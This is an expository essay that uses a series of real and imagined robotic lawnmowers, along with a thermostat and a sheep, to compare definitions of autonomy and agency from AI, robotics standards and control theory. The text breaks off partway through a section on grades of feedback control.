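# Simple Autonomous Machines and Agents: How to Tell Them Apart

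## The question and six lawnmowers to try it on

A robotic lawnmower is a small machine, nearly always battery-driven, that cuts grass without anyone pushing or steering it. A sheep does much the same job. Both roam over a lawn, turn back at the edge, pause and start again. Most people would call the mower an ordinary machine but not the sheep, though it is harder to say which difference justifies this. The sheep gets its energy from the grass it eats, its wounds heal by themselves, it grew from a lamb, and it seems to want things. A mower has none of these features, but an engineer could add some of them one at a time. People who agree about the sheep may well disagree about which addition would make the mower more than a machine.

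Sheep already do the work of lawnmowers on some solar farms, where weeds grow tall enough to shade the panels. Kochendoerfer, Westbrook and colleagues (2025), in *Co-location of sheep grazing and solar energy production yields agrotechnological synergies*, report that a healthy, well-managed flock prevents the shading without any mowing. About 7 to 11% of installed solar capacity used grazing in 2024, according to Andrew, Antoszewski and colleagues, in *Sheep grazing as sustainable vegetation management for solar energy production*. A site's owner can pay for either sheep or mowers and get the same result, so we can't tell the two apart by looking at the grass.

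### Three questions in one

People who ask whether a mower is "really autonomous" may be asking any of three things.

People who ask whether a machine is autonomous may want to know whether it works without a person. A machine that runs with nobody at the controls, under rules its designer fixed, is automatic. Roboticists use "autonomous" for something slightly stronger. *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2021), a glossary from the international standards body ISO, defines autonomy as the ability to perform intended tasks based on current state and sensing, without human intervention. In philosophy and biology, the word means governed by one's own rules, which is a much stronger requirement than ISO's.

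Or they may want to know whether the mower acts for goals. A system that senses its surroundings and acts on them in pursuit of goals is an agent, at least on the loosest definition. It is easy to move from the engineers' question to this one without noticing. The roboticist George Bekey (1998) does so in *On autonomous robots* when he defines a robot as a machine that senses, thinks and acts, "i.e., an agent", which makes every robot an agent by definition.

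The remaining question is whether the mower keeps itself going. A self-sufficient system obtains all the energy it uses through its own behaviour. A self-maintaining system repairs or replaces its own worn or broken parts. A self-sustaining system does both over long periods without help.

A yes to one of these questions does not imply a yes to the others. A thermostat can switch a boiler on and off all winter without anyone's help. But it does not keep itself going, because it runs on mains power and an electrician replaces it when its contacts wear out. People disagree about whether it has the goal of keeping the room warm.

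A solar-powered buoy can flash its lamp for years without anyone bringing it fuel, so it depends less on people for energy than any mower with a plug. But it doesn't pursue anything, even sunlight, which falls on it wherever it floats. A crew also still has to come out to scrape the hull and change the lamp.

A working sheepdog has goals by almost anyone's definition, and it heals when a thorn cuts it. But its owner feeds it every evening and, for much of the day, whistles to send it left or right. The dog is an agent even though it doesn't feed itself or work entirely without a person.

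People draw these lines for different purposes. Someone building a robot to stay out for years needs to know which jobs still require a human visit, because each one limits how long the robot can stay out. A theorist of agency needs a definition that does not accidentally include every thermostat. Others only need words to describe a machine. The Swedish manufacturer Husqvarna wrote in its *Workshop Manual Solar Mower* (1998) that under a cloudy sky the mower takes only a short charge before it drives off, "hoping to find a sunnier part" of the grass. The country-living magazine Grit wrote that a mower called the LawnBott Evolution "feeds itself when it gets hungry". A buyer can learn from that phrase that the mower docks without help, but the magazine gave no evidence that the mower has an appetite.

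### The parts of a mower that steers itself

Husqvarna's solar mower is simple enough for its parts to illustrate the basic terms of control. A sensor turns a condition in the world into a signal. The mower's front bumper hangs on two spring-loaded levers, which press small switches when it hits a tree. A coil between the front wheels picks up the electromagnetic field of a wire around the lawn. Under the body, a copper rivet and a zinc plate form a crude battery that produces 0.7 volts when long, wet grass touches it. This voltage signals that the lawn is too damp to cut.

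An actuator does the reverse and turns a signal into a physical effect. Two reversible 12-volt motors drive the wheels and can run in opposite directions, so the mower can turn tightly. A separate motor spins the cutting disc.

The controller, here a circuit board with a microprocessor, sits between the sensors and the actuators. When a bumper switch closes, the controller backs the mower away and then turns it left or right, depending on which of the two switches closed.

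Feedback is control in which the measured result of an action changes the next action. In the solar mower, for example, a sensor measures the cutting motor's speed, and the controller uses this to work out how hard the grass is resisting. If the resistance rises above its average for the last few minutes, the mower can start driving in a spiral, which keeps it in the long patch. Once the resistance drops sharply, it returns to its normal pattern. A mower that drove the same spiral at a fixed time every morning might cut the same patch, but without feedback.

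An essential variable is a quantity that must stay within limits for the system to keep working. Body temperature is one for a sheep, and charge is the obvious one for a battery mower. Husqvarna's *Workshop Manual Auto Mower / Solar Mower*, from about 2000, describes how the mains-charged model protects its charge. At 50% of full charge, the mower stops spiral mowing and starts to search for its charging station. If it hasn't found the station after five minutes, it also switches off the cutting motor, which saves about 60% of its energy. If the battery still runs out, the mower stops and shows an error message until someone carries it back to the station.

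### Robotic mowers since the 1950s

Ideas for automating mowing are nearly a hundred years old, and the first attempt to sell a robotic mower came in the 1950s, according to *Robotic mowing technology in turfgrass management*, a review by McElroy, Strickland and colleagues (2025). They write that two problems held the machines back: locating the mower precisely (positioning) and recognizing the objects around it (sensing).

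Early designs avoided the positioning problem by marking the route underground. *1961 – Jacobsen Automatic Lawnmower*, a page on a robot history website, reproduces a description of one. Wires ran under the lawn, spaced to suit the width of the blade, and two coils about six inches apart hung in front of the steering wheel. The voltage in each coil rose as it neared the wire, so a difference between the two voltages showed which way the mower had drifted.

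The American inventor S. Lawrence Bellinger thought burying so much cable cost too much. His patent *Lawn mower*, filed in October 1964 according to one of his later patents, describes a mower that needs a wire only around the edge of the lawn. The mower travels at random inside the wire. When its coils detect the 3-kilohertz boundary signal, it stops, reverses, steers towards a right angle with the boundary and sets off in a straight line. A knock on the bumper also reverses it. If the bumper closes while the mower is in the boundary signal, the mower shuts itself off, because backing out could take it over the edge. Relays control all of this, with no computer on board. The design went on sale as the MowBot in 1969, for about $800.

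A petrol-driven rival, first sold in Georgia in 1971, used the older approach. The Henry Ford museum's *Mowtron* (2021) describes how the mower followed copper wire laid in a set pattern, stopped when its bumpers touched something, and returned to the garage when it finished. It cost around $1,000 with installation. Hubert Wenzel, a licensed dealer, displayed one at garden shows and ran another at home, but never sold any.

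These machines cast doubt on Husqvarna's (2025) claim that its 1995 solar mower is "believed to be" the first commercial robotic mower. The year is also doubtful. Farm Show's *Robot Mower*, whose text dates it to early 1994, reports that Husqvarna was already selling the Belgian-designed machine in Europe for about $3,000. Husqvarna may be counting from a later, wider launch. An American version, the Weed Eater Robotic, sold for about $2,000, and Farm Show's *Robot Mower Now On The Market* reports that its boundary wire also ran on solar power, from a small separate unit. In 2025 Husqvarna found a 1995 model still running in Motala, Sweden, and the mower's owner said he had replaced only the blades.

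The next mowers returned to a charging station when they needed power. Husqvarna dates its first, the Automower, to 1998. For some years all the types sold side by side. The Christian Science Monitor's *Can't get a kid to mow?* (June 2000) lists both the $795 Robomow and, for readers who dislike recharging batteries, Husqvarna's solar model. The Automower Solar Hybrid, which drew part of its power from the sun and the rest from the mains, reached the United States in 2008, as Seed Daily's *Husqvarna Launches Solar Powered Lawnmower* (2008) reported. Husqvarna has since discontinued it.

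The buried wire has been the last part to disappear. In the United States most robotic mowers still wandered at random inside a wire until 2023, when satellite positioning precise enough for systematic mowing arrived. None of the mowers tested for Consumer Reports' *3 Best Robotic Lawn Mowers of 2026, Expert-Tested and Reviewed* (2026) needed a wire. Prices ran from about $800 to more than $2,500. In July 2026 the FCC (2026), the American communications regulator, stopped authorizing most new foreign-made mobile robots, though shops may still sell models it had already approved. Consumer Reports explains that mowers fall under the rule because it covers mobile devices above 4.4 pounds that can move, navigate, avoid obstacles and take commands from a distance, without regard to goals or energy.

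### Mowers A to F

The six mowers below cut the same lawn with the same kind of blade. Each differs from the one before in a single respect.

Mower A has only a timer and measures nothing outside itself. It starts at nine o'clock, drives a fixed series of straight runs and turns, and stops after an hour. If someone leaves a chair on the lawn, A drives into it and pushes until the hour is up. The Mowtron is close to A, but its bumpers and wire-following put it slightly ahead.

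Mower B adds bump and boundary sensors, so it turns away from the chair and the edge of the lawn, as Bellinger's machine did. Its owner still has to plug it in.

Mower C can also measure its own charge and find its way back to a dock. When its battery runs low, it drives there, recharges from the mains and goes out again. This repeated round of working, finding fuel and refuelling is the work-refuel cycle. Husqvarna's 2022 manual for the Automower 105 describes a mower that "continuously alternates between mowing and charging". According to the manual, the owner should inspect the mower every week and replace any worn parts.

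Mower D has solar panels instead of a dock. Its controller reads the voltage from the panels, so it can detect shade and move on. In strong sun, Husqvarna's version charged fully before it set off, and in the evening it stopped for the night. pv magazine's *PV-powered robotic lawn mower from New Zealand* (2023) describes a more recent design, Massey University's SunScout Pro, which slides out two extra panels and tracks the sun when its battery is low.

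Mower E gets its energy by burning or digesting its clippings. MIT Technology Review (2001) described the nearest real machine, a wheeled robot called Gastronome. Bacteria on board broke down sugar and charged its battery. Its inventor, Stuart Wilkinson, suggested a mower that runs on its clippings as an eventual product.

Mower F does everything E does and also repairs itself. It detects a blunt blade or a failing wheel motor and fits a replacement without help. Unlike a living cell, it does not make its parts from raw materials. A machine that made its own parts and outer boundary this way would also be self-producing.

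| Mower | Source of energy | What people still do | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Battery that the owner charges | Charge, clear the lawn, repair | Imagined baseline, easy to build |
| B | Battery that the owner charges | Charge, repair | Sold since 1969 |
| C | Mains, through a dock | Supply electricity, repair | The usual type on sale in 2026 |
| D | Sunlight | Repair | Sold in the 1990s; newer prototype in 2023 |
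| E | Its own clippings | Repair | Imagined; a sugar-digesting robot exists |
| F | Its own clippings | Nothing routine | Imagined |

A thermostat and a sheep serve as fixed points at either end of the row of mowers. In an old-fashioned thermostat, a strip of two metals bends as the room cools, closes a contact and starts the boiler. It has a sensor and feedback, yet hardly anyone thinks it is more than a simple machine. If a test gives mower B a high mark for turning at the fence, we need a reason not to give the thermostat one too. The sheep is an adult ewe on a pasture with enough grass and water all year. She finds her own food, digests it and builds her body out of it. Even she is not completely independent, since a farmer shears her, treats her feet and mends the fence.

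## Choosing a definition of agent

Whether mower B is an agent depends more on the definition of agent than on the mower. Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, collected ten definitions then in use, plus a list of frequently asked questions whose compilers declined to define the term. Franklin and Graesser suspected that each definition, including their own, grew out of the examples its author had in mind. For almost every author, those examples were software, such as programs that gather information for a user. A definition made for software can still be useful for lawnmowers, but it may include conditions that hardly matter for them and omit some that do.

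### Definitions from artificial intelligence

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's 1995 textbook gives the best-known definition, which Franklin and Graesser quote. Russell and Norvig count something as an agent if we can regard it as using sensors to perceive its surroundings and effectors (actuators) to act on them. By this definition, Mower B is an agent because it detects the boundary wire with its coils and acts with its wheels, while Mower A, which has wheels but no sensors, is not.

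Whether A is an agent depends on what counts as a sensor. Franklin and Graesser point out that if an environment is whatever supplies input and receives output, every computer program is an agent. A is also an agent under that definition of an environment, because its owner supplies input by setting the timer.

In *Modeling Adaptive Autonomous Agents*, Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab adds goals, describing an agent as a system that tries to fulfil its goals in complex, changing surroundings. An agent is autonomous if it decides for itself how to turn sensor readings into motor commands, and adaptive if it improves with experience. One of her examples is a vacuuming robot, so mower B surely qualifies. The thermostat is a harder case, because a room full of people opening windows is complex but the thermostat measures only its temperature. Her 1995 wording, which Franklin and Graesser also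 quote, covers only computational systems with "goals or tasks for which they are designed", so it excludes a sheep, which nobody designed.

Brustoloni's 1991 definition requires "autonomous, purposeful action in the real world", which excludes software. Brustoloni also wanted agents to respond promptly to outside events that could happen at any time. Mower B does this when it hits a chair, but mower A does not. "Purposeful" is a modest requirement, though, because the simplest class in Brustoloni's taxonomy, the regulation agent, reacts to each input as it arrives and neither plans nor learns. Mower B fits this description, and so does the thermostat, which Franklin and Graesser think probably gave the class its name.

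David Poole and Alan Mackworth's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: foundations of computational agents* has the widest definition. It calls anything that acts in an environment an agent, including a worm, the wind, gravity and a lamp. Mower A and the rain that falls on it are both agents in this sense. Poole and Mackworth then distinguish purposive agents, which prefer some states of the world and act to bring them about, from all other agents, which they group together as "nature".

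The thermostat counts as purposive because its designer built in a preference for a pleasant temperature, though the thermostat arguably does not know this. A dog can count as purposive or non-purposive, because Poole and Mackworth treat purposiveness as an assumption that a modeller may or may not find appropriate. In the 2023 edition, the section *Agents Situated in Environments* starts with a stricter description of an agent as a coupling of perception, reasoning and acting, which the wind lacks. But it still counts the thermostat as an agent and describes nature as a group of non-purposive agents.

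The definition in Wooldridge and Jennings (1995), *Intelligent agents*, is harder for Mower B to meet. Their "weak notion" of an agent is a computer system with four properties. Autonomy means working without direct intervention and having some control over its actions and internal state. Social ability means interacting with other agents, possibly including people, through some kind of language. Reactivity means responding promptly to changes in the environment. Pro-activeness means taking the initiative in pursuit of a goal instead of only responding.

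Mower B is autonomous and reactive, but apart from driving straight ahead, it only responds to wires and bumps. Mower C has a better claim to initiative because it heads for its dock without being prompted by anything on the lawn. A sceptic could reply that C is also reacting, to a signal from its own battery. Neither mower communicates with anyone. A phone app would give C a sort of social ability, but it would be odd if adding an app turned a machine into an agent. Franklin and Graesser raised the same difficulty by asking about a payroll program with a graphical interface and a very primitive language.

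Wooldridge and Jennings also describe a stronger notion of agent, common among AI researchers, in which people think of the system or build it in terms of mental states such as belief and intention. Thinking of a system this way seems too easy a test on its own, because Husqvarna's remark about a solar mower "hoping" for sun would then go some way towards making that mower an agent.

Three years later, Jennings, Sycara and Wooldridge (1998), in *A Roadmap of Agent Research and Development*, defined an agent as a computer system, situated in an environment, that can act flexibly and autonomously to meet its design objectives. By flexible they mean responsive, pro-active and social. They count a thermostat as situated, because it receives sensory input and changes its surroundings, and as autonomous, because it acts without direct human intervention. But they don't call it an agent, because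 it isn't flexible. They say the same of the control system of a nuclear reactor, so making a mower more complicated would not be enough to make it an agent on their definition.

### Franklin and Graesser's definition, clause by clause

Franklin and Graesser had reached the opposite conclusion about the thermostat. They started with things they were confident are agents: people, most animals, some mobile robots, software agents and the simulated creatures of artificial life. Then they looked for what these have in common. They defined an autonomous agent as a system "situated within and a part of an environment" that senses this environment and acts on it over time, "in pursuit of its own agenda", and whose actions affect what it senses later.

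An agent must be situated in an environment, and the same system may be an agent in one environment but not in another. Franklin and Graesser give the example of a robot with only visual sensors, which is not an agent in the dark. By the same reasoning, a robotic mower that has coils to detect a boundary wire but no bumper sensor would not be an agent on a lawn without a wire.

The system has to *sense and act* itself, without someone else to feed it input or to interpret and use its output. Franklin (1997), in *Autonomous Agents as Embodied AI*, illustrates this with a hammer. The hammer changes the nail, but it is the carpenter who acts, using the hammer as an instrument. He says the same of a car and its driver, and it also applies to a mower that someone pushes.

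The *over time* clause requires an agent to keep running. A payroll program runs once and then, in Franklin and Graesser's words, "goes into a coma" until someone calls it again. While discussing another definition, they wonder about a payroll program that calls itself on a certain day of the month. Mower A is much like that program, since its timer starts it every morning. It may well satisfy this clause, even though it senses nothing.

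Franklin and Graesser let a machine's "own agenda" consist of goals that a designer put there. Franklin traces every agenda back to built-in or evolved sources of motivation, which he calls drives. More complex agents derive goals from their drives, and then smaller goals from those. A thermostat's drive, to keep the temperature within a range, is hardwired. Franklin says that some statements of drives, including this one, just describe a straightforward causal mechanism inside the agent. "Own" therefore means little more than that the mechanism is inside the machine. Mower B has an agenda in this sense, since its circuits keep it inside the wire and away from obstacles.

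The clause *affects what it senses later* requires the system's actions to change what its sensors later detect. When mower B turns away from the wire, the signal in its coils weakens. When the thermostat starts the boiler, the room warms and the metal strip bends back. A payroll program could loosely be said to sense the world through its input and act on it through its output, but what it prints this month does not normally change what it reads next month, so it fails this clause as well as the one about time.

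We can't tell whether a program is an agent from the kind of work it does. Franklin and Graesser note that a spell checker attached to a word processor is typically not an agent, for the same reasons as the payroll program, but one that watches someone type and corrects mistakes on the fly might be. Likewise, a machine that cuts grass may or may not be an agent.

The thermostat and a bacterium both satisfy every clause. Franklin and Graesser accepted this, remarking that "strange things sometimes happen at the extremes." They also accepted that an agent can contain other agents. Each control layer of a robot called Herbert senses and acts to perform its own task, so they count each layer as an agent. If mower C had separate layers for mowing, avoiding the boundary and docking, it could contain three agents, which makes the definition awkward to use for deciding whether the whole mower is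 an agent.

They argue that only mathematical concepts have sharp edges, so a precise definition of something in the real world, including theirs, "must fail around the edges". They also say that their definition covers too large a class to be useful as it stands, and suggest narrowing it with further properties such as learning, communication or mobility. By mobility they mean moving from one computer to another, so a mower that drives around is not mobile in this sense.

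Their treatment of the thermostat is also in tension with their own list of properties. They write that every agent is goal-oriented, meaning that it "does not simply act in response to the environment", but a thermostat appears to do nothing more than respond to its environment. Jennings and colleagues describe pro-activeness in nearly the same words, and they exclude the thermostat. The two groups disagree about whether holding a room at 20 degrees is pursuing a goal or only reacting to temperature. Examining the mechanism would not settle this, because they already agree on how a thermostat works.

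### How roboticists draw the line

Bekey defines a robot as a machine that senses, thinks and acts, but this definition doesn't specify how much mower B would have to think. It apparently wouldn't have to think much, since the publisher's description of Bekey's *Autonomous Robots* counts the Roomba robot vacuum as an example. Bekey stresses that robots, unlike software agents, have bodies. Their moving parts rub and heat up, their measurements are noisy, and "alas, parts break". He treats breakage as unavoidable, though, and does not require robots to repair it.

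ISO's 2021 vocabulary defines a robot as a "programmed actuated mechanism with a degree of autonomy" that moves about, handles things or positions them. The degree of autonomy depends on the quality of its decisions and its independence from people. A remote-controlled arm without enough autonomy is a "robotic device". Mower B is a robot under this definition, but mower A is not, despite its motors and program, because ISO requires autonomy to be based on "current state and sensing".

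The draft that ISO says will replace the 2021 edition, *Robotics* (2025), keeps both definitions. ISO lists it as being in the enquiry phase with its members. The draft also distinguishes automatic mode, in which a robot executes programmed tasks, from autonomous mode, in which it accomplishes an assigned mission without direct human intervention. Mower A's fixed routine is automatic in this sense, while B's wandering inside the wire is closer to a mission. But the standard for autonomous mode is not high, since the draft's example is a service robot waiting for a command.

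The International Electrotechnical Commission's safety standard for robotic lawnmowers, *Household and similar electrical appliances* (2020), defines automatic mode as "autonomous operation of the machine" without a manual controller. Because the standard doesn't distinguish "automatic" from "autonomous", a buyer can't learn much from which word the manufacturer prints on the box.

The European version of this standard does separate mower A from mower B, through its safety requirements. SIST's *Safety of household and similar appliances* (2021), the Slovenian edition, requires sensors that detect obstructions. After a collision, the mower must change direction and free the sensor within three seconds, or stop its blades. It may push against an obstacle with at most 260 newtons in the first half second and 130 newtons after that. It must not cross the edge of its working area by more than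 its own length. Mower A, which pushes a chair until the hour is up, could not comply, but mower B could if its collisions stayed within the force limits.

*Autonomous Systems* (2009), a report by Britain's Royal Academy of Engineering, describes a scale that runs from controlled systems, such as an ordinary car, through supervised ones, such as a programmed lathe, and automatic ones, such as a lift, to autonomous ones. Autonomous systems adapt, learn and make "decisions" (the quotation marks are the Academy's). Mower A, with its programmed runs, is somewhere near the lathe. Mower B resembles the lift, which carries out fixed functions without an operator. So do the other four mowers as described so far, because none of them learns. The report places the levels on a continuum with no fixed distinction between them, so the scale can rank the mowers but does not give a point at which one becomes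 autonomous.

### The mowers against the definitions

The table gives the verdict of each definition. It treats the mowers as the previous section described them, without phone apps or learning software.

| Definition | Thermostat | A | B | C, D, E and F | Sheep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russell and Norvig: agent | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Maes: agent | Doubtful | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
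| Brustoloni: autonomous agent | Probably | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Poole and Mackworth: agent | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Franklin and Graesser: autonomous agent | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Jennings and colleagues: agent | No | No | No | No, for lack of social ability | Not a computer system |
| Bekey: robot | Doubtful | No | Yes | Yes | Not a machine |
| ISO: robot | No | No | Yes | Yes | Not a programmed mechanism |
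| Royal Academy of Engineering: autonomous system | No | No | No | No | Not an engineered system |

Most of these definitions count mower B as an agent. The biggest change in the table is between A and B, which adds sensors, and nothing changes after that. C, D, E and F share a column because none of the definitions distinguishes a mower that runs on mains electricity from one that runs on sunlight or grass, or from one that also replaces its own motor.

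None of the agent definitions mentions where the energy comes from. Maes comes closest. She allows that an agent's goals may be internal needs to keep "within certain viability zones", which is very near the idea of an essential variable, and she lists "keeping the battery charged" among a robot's competences. But a robot can be an agent without either of these, and one that keeps its battery charged may do so from a wall socket. Franklin and Graesser write that no one should need to feed an agent input, but they mean information, not energy.

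In the 2023 edition of Poole and Mackworth's book, *Agents Situated in Environments* lists everything that an agent's actions depend on: prior knowledge, stimuli, past experience, goals or preferences, and abilities. Energy is not on the list, though a mower with a flat battery loses most of its abilities. An exclusive focus on software does not explain the omission, since an earlier edition uses robots as a main example.

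The IEC safety standard for lawnmowers treats energy as a hazard. It does not cover the additional risks of machines with combustion engines or fuel cells, so mower E would need other rules. The standard also uses "machine" to mean the mower without its charging station. That is convenient for a safety engineer, but anyone judging whether C looks after itself would have to remember that the charging station is not part of C.

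Energy can also enter a definition indirectly, through the task. *Autonomy and Metrics of Autonomy*, a paper on control engineering, calls a system autonomous with respect to a set of goals, under a set of uncertainties, if it can achieve those goals by itself. If the goal is to cut grass until the battery runs down, mower B is autonomous. If the goal is to keep the lawn short until October, B is not, because someone has to plug it in. C is, provided that nothing breaks and the power stays on. If the uncertainties include power cuts, C is no longer autonomous, but D may be. ISO's phrase "intended tasks" could work in the same way, but the reader has to decide how long the task lasts.

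### Agency as a tool of analysis

One response to such broad definitions is to treat the notion of an agent as "a tool for analyzing systems, not an absolute characterization", as Russell and Norvig do in a passage that Franklin and Graesser quote. A designer who treats a mower as an agent has to list its sensors, actions and goals, and will notice if one of them is missing. A broad definition can serve this purpose even if a thermostat also counts as an agent.

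Wooldridge and Jennings use an example from the computer scientist Yoav Shoham to show that describing something as an agent can be coherent but not useful. Shoham observes that we could describe a light switch as a very cooperative agent that transmits current whenever it believes we want it to, and we tell it what we want by flicking it. This description fits everything the switch does, but it gains us nothing because we already have a simpler account of the mechanism. On this approach, it is worth calling something an agent when that is the simplest description that accounts for its behaviour.

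This standard is useful for comparing the mowers. We can predict everything mower A will do from a timetable. For B, "it turns when it reaches the wire" is as short as any description of what B wants. C's owner may do better by saying that C is trying to get back to its dock, since this description predicts that C will try again after someone moves it. The engineer who wrote C's program may not need the word "trying". The most useful description therefore depends on how much the observer knows, and a later section tests attempts to make such relative descriptions exact.

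But treating "agent" as a tool of analysis will not satisfy someone who wants to know whether mower F differs in kind from mower C, because we can usefully model both mowers and the thermostat as agents.

### Definitions that require more

Another response is to raise the requirements. Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025), in *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*, set three conditions. An agent must be able to build a model of the world, use it to evaluate the likely consequences of different actions, and reliably carry out the action with the highest expected utility. To find the expected utility of an action, we multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results:

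E = Σ pⱼ × Uⱼ

Here pⱼ is the probability of outcome j if the agent takes the action, and Uⱼ is the value of that outcome. In Adlam and colleagues' example, someone is deciding whether to walk to campus or take the bus. Exercise is worth +5 and getting wet −10, so a wet walk is worth −5 and a dry one +5. If the chance of rain is 0.8, walking scores (0.8 × −5) + (0.2 × 5) = −3, so the person should take the bus if it scores higher. Adlam and colleagues don't suppose real agents do this calculation, but they think it captures the rough form of many decisions.

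Adlam and colleagues compare their conditions with a ranking of agents from a later edition of Russell and Norvig. Simple reflex agents rank lowest. They follow fixed rules, and examples include a thermostat, a robot vacuum that turns when it meets an obstacle, and Mower B. A vacuum that keeps track of where it has been is a model-based reflex agent. Goal-based agents use a model to check which actions would achieve an aim, and utility-based agents also score the possible outcomes and pick the best. Only utility-based agents come close to what Adlam and colleagues mean by agency.

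A mower could meet their conditions if it had a map of the lawn and a forecast, and worked out whether to cut the shady side now or charge first. But its owner might still have to charge its battery by hand. Mower F might digest its clippings and replace its motors by following fixed rules, without deliberating. If deliberation is the test, the hand-charged mower is an agent and F is not. The test may be a good one for decision-making, but it doesn't distinguish mowers by whether they power and repair themselves.

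Adlam and colleagues argue that a stored list of responses could not feasibly replace a model in a complex setting, because the list would need an entry for every combination of circumstances. Mower B needs only a very short list because its owner has simplified the lawn by putting a wire around it.

They also cite experiments in which people's sense of agency was strongest when they had alternatives that led to different outcomes. This is evidence about how deliberate choice feels to humans, but it doesn't show that a simpler creature is not an agent. In *Agency*, the philosopher Elisabeth Pacherie (2026) argues that starting from the human case makes it difficult to give a positive account of more elementary forms of agency, and she looks for the minimal conditions that simpler behaviour must meet. We may not know whether a grazing sheep compares expected utilities, but we are surer that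 she is an agent than we are of any theory on which she has to, and this is a good reason to take Pacherie's argument seriously.

Adlam and colleagues do not claim that their definition of an agent is the only correct one. They chose it to examine theories that locate human decision-making in quantum processes, and a definition that counts thermostats as agents would be useless for that purpose.

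A definition could instead require self-maintenance. The roboticist Luc Steels requires an agent to sustain itself, and Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde include a related condition in their definition. Later sections apply both conditions to the mowers. Such a requirement would separate C from F, but a definition that includes it can still be broad. Adlam and colleagues mention the biologist Michael Levin's argument that even a memory can count as an agent, because a traumatic memory keeps itself going despite a person's efforts to suppress it. Anyone who uses self-maintenance as the test therefore has to say what the system must maintain and by what means.

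### Which definition to use for which purpose

Someone buying or certifying a mower can use the robotics standards. These draw a distinction that matters for the safety of children and furniture, without anyone having to decide whether the machine has goals. For a mower that must work unattended for a season or longer, the control engineers' definition is better, because it requires the designer to state the task, its duration and the disturbances the machine must handle.

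Maes's definition or Franklin and Graesser's suits someone designing the control system, because both direct attention to the sensors, the goals and the loop between action and sensing. Jennings and colleagues' definition is more useful for software in which several programs have to cooperate, because its social condition is relevant there. That condition is mostly a hindrance for a single mower on a lawn.

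Questions of responsibility need a different definition. The Royal Academy of Engineering drew up its scale partly because it is harder to say who is responsible for a fault when a machine learns and decides. A lawyer investigating a mower accident would want to know whether the machine followed a fixed rule or weighed alternatives. Adlam and colleagues' conditions are more informative here than a definition that every robot vacuum meets.

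The business sense of "agentic" is not suited to classifying lawnmowers. Benthall and Clark (2025), in *Validity Is What You Need*, compare five definitions of agents and "agentic AI". The classic one is a system that senses and acts to achieve specified goals, and the legal one is a person who acts on behalf of another. The definition they take from industry requires a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots. Their own definition describes a way of delivering software that carries out several steps within a company's operations. They accept that a robot exploring the deep sea by itself would not be agentic AI in this sense. Mower F would not be either, though a payroll service that took several steps inside a company's systems could be.

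Franklin and Graesser's definition is the best starting point for comparing a machine with an animal. It applies to both without changing its terms, and it excludes mower A for a clear reason. But meeting the definition should count for little, because a thermostat meets it too. Further conditions, such as obtaining energy or repairing damage, then have to be added explicitly and one at a time. It also helps to state the environment and period in which something counts as an agent. Mower B, for example, is an agent on a lawn with a working boundary wire, for as long as its battery lasts.

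## Testing what the machine senses and controls

Most of the definitions that count mower B as an agent and exclude mower A do so because B senses the lawn. A spectator may not see this difference. If the owner has measured the lawn carefully and cleared it, A follows its programmed runs and turns just short of the flower bed, as if it had sensed the flowers. We have to interfere with the machine to find out whether it is responding to anything.

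### The disturbance test

A toilet cistern is good for practice. *The Engineering of Purpose*, a history of feedback devices, suggests lifting the lid and pressing the flush lever lightly for a few seconds, so that only some of the water escapes. The float sinks and opens a valve, and the cistern refills to its old level. If we let out more water but hold the float up by hand, the valve stays shut and the level stays low. So the cistern needs the float to compensate for lost water.

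The same procedure works on a mower with its blades switched off:

1. Guess what the machine might be keeping steady, such as its speed, its charge or its position inside the wire.
2. Predict what a disturbance would do to this quantity if the machine did nothing about it. A mower whose motors get constant power, for example, slows down on a hill.
3. Disturb the machine from outside. Turn it through 90 degrees, tilt the ground with a board, shade its panels or put a chair in its way.
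4. Compare the result with the prediction. If the quantity changes much less than expected, and the machine does something that opposes the disturbance, it is probably controlling that quantity.
5. Block the sensor that seems to be responsible and repeat the disturbance. The compensation should disappear.

William Powers, an American control theorist, devised a similar procedure for people and animals, which his followers call the test for the controlled variable.

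The last step matters because some things return to their old state without sensing anything. A marble rolls back to the bottom of a bowl. A mower that hits a kerb at a shallow angle may slide along it and stay on the lawn, even if it has no sensors.

If we turn mower A through 90 degrees, it drives the rest of its runs in the wrong direction and ends up in the flowers. Mower B meets the wire at a different point and turns back. B doesn't return to its earlier heading or place, so it controls only whether it stays inside the wire. It never measures the length of the grass, so it can't control that, and it would run the same way on a carpet with a wire around it. Husqvarna's solar mower, which measured the resistance of the grass and stayed in long patches, came closer to controlling the length of the grass, which was what its owner cared about.

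The test needs more than one trial, because a mower that turns at random will sometimes turn the right way by luck. Many mowers also stop when someone lifts them, so the tester then has to restart the machine before testing its other sensors.

### Four grades of control

A machine may run through a fixed sequence, use feedback on the outside world, use feedback on its own state, or reorganise its own control when things go badly. Much of this ranking goes back to *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943), which classified an object's behaviour by how its output relates to its input, regardless of what the object is made of.

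"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" calls behaviour active if the object itself supplies the energy for it, even if it stored that energy earlier. A battery mower's behaviour is active, and a thrown stone's is passive. Active behaviour is purposeful if we can interpret it as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with something else. The paper then divides purposeful behaviour by whether it uses feedback, and behaviour that uses feedback by whether it involves prediction.

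Mower A follows a fixed sequence, like a clock. Rosenblueth and colleagues deny that a clock is purposeful, because its orderly movement has no final condition. But their paper leaves some room to argue that A is purposeful. It says that purposeful behaviour may be considered to require feedback, yet it also allows for purposeful behaviour without signals from the goal during the action. Its examples are a snake that strikes too fast to correct its aim and a machine set to hit a lamp that it cannot detect. A's owner could say that A is set to cover the lawn in the same sense, although A cannot correct an error.

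*Feedback on the outside world.* The 1943 paper's example is a target-seeking torpedo, which steers by signals from the ship it is chasing. Mower B also uses this kind of feedback. Such machines can fail by overcorrecting. If a light-seeking machine overshoots a moving lamp, it turns back too far the other way, and the swings grow until it misses the lamp altogether. Rosenblueth and colleagues noticed that patients with damage to the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, make similar swings when lifting a glass of water, and spill it. They suggested that the cerebellum's main job is to control this sort of feedback. For a tester, a mower's weaving from side to side along a guide wire is evidence of feedback.

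Prediction makes this kind of control more effective. An amoeba follows a source without anticipating where the source will go, whereas a cat runs towards where the mouse is about to be.

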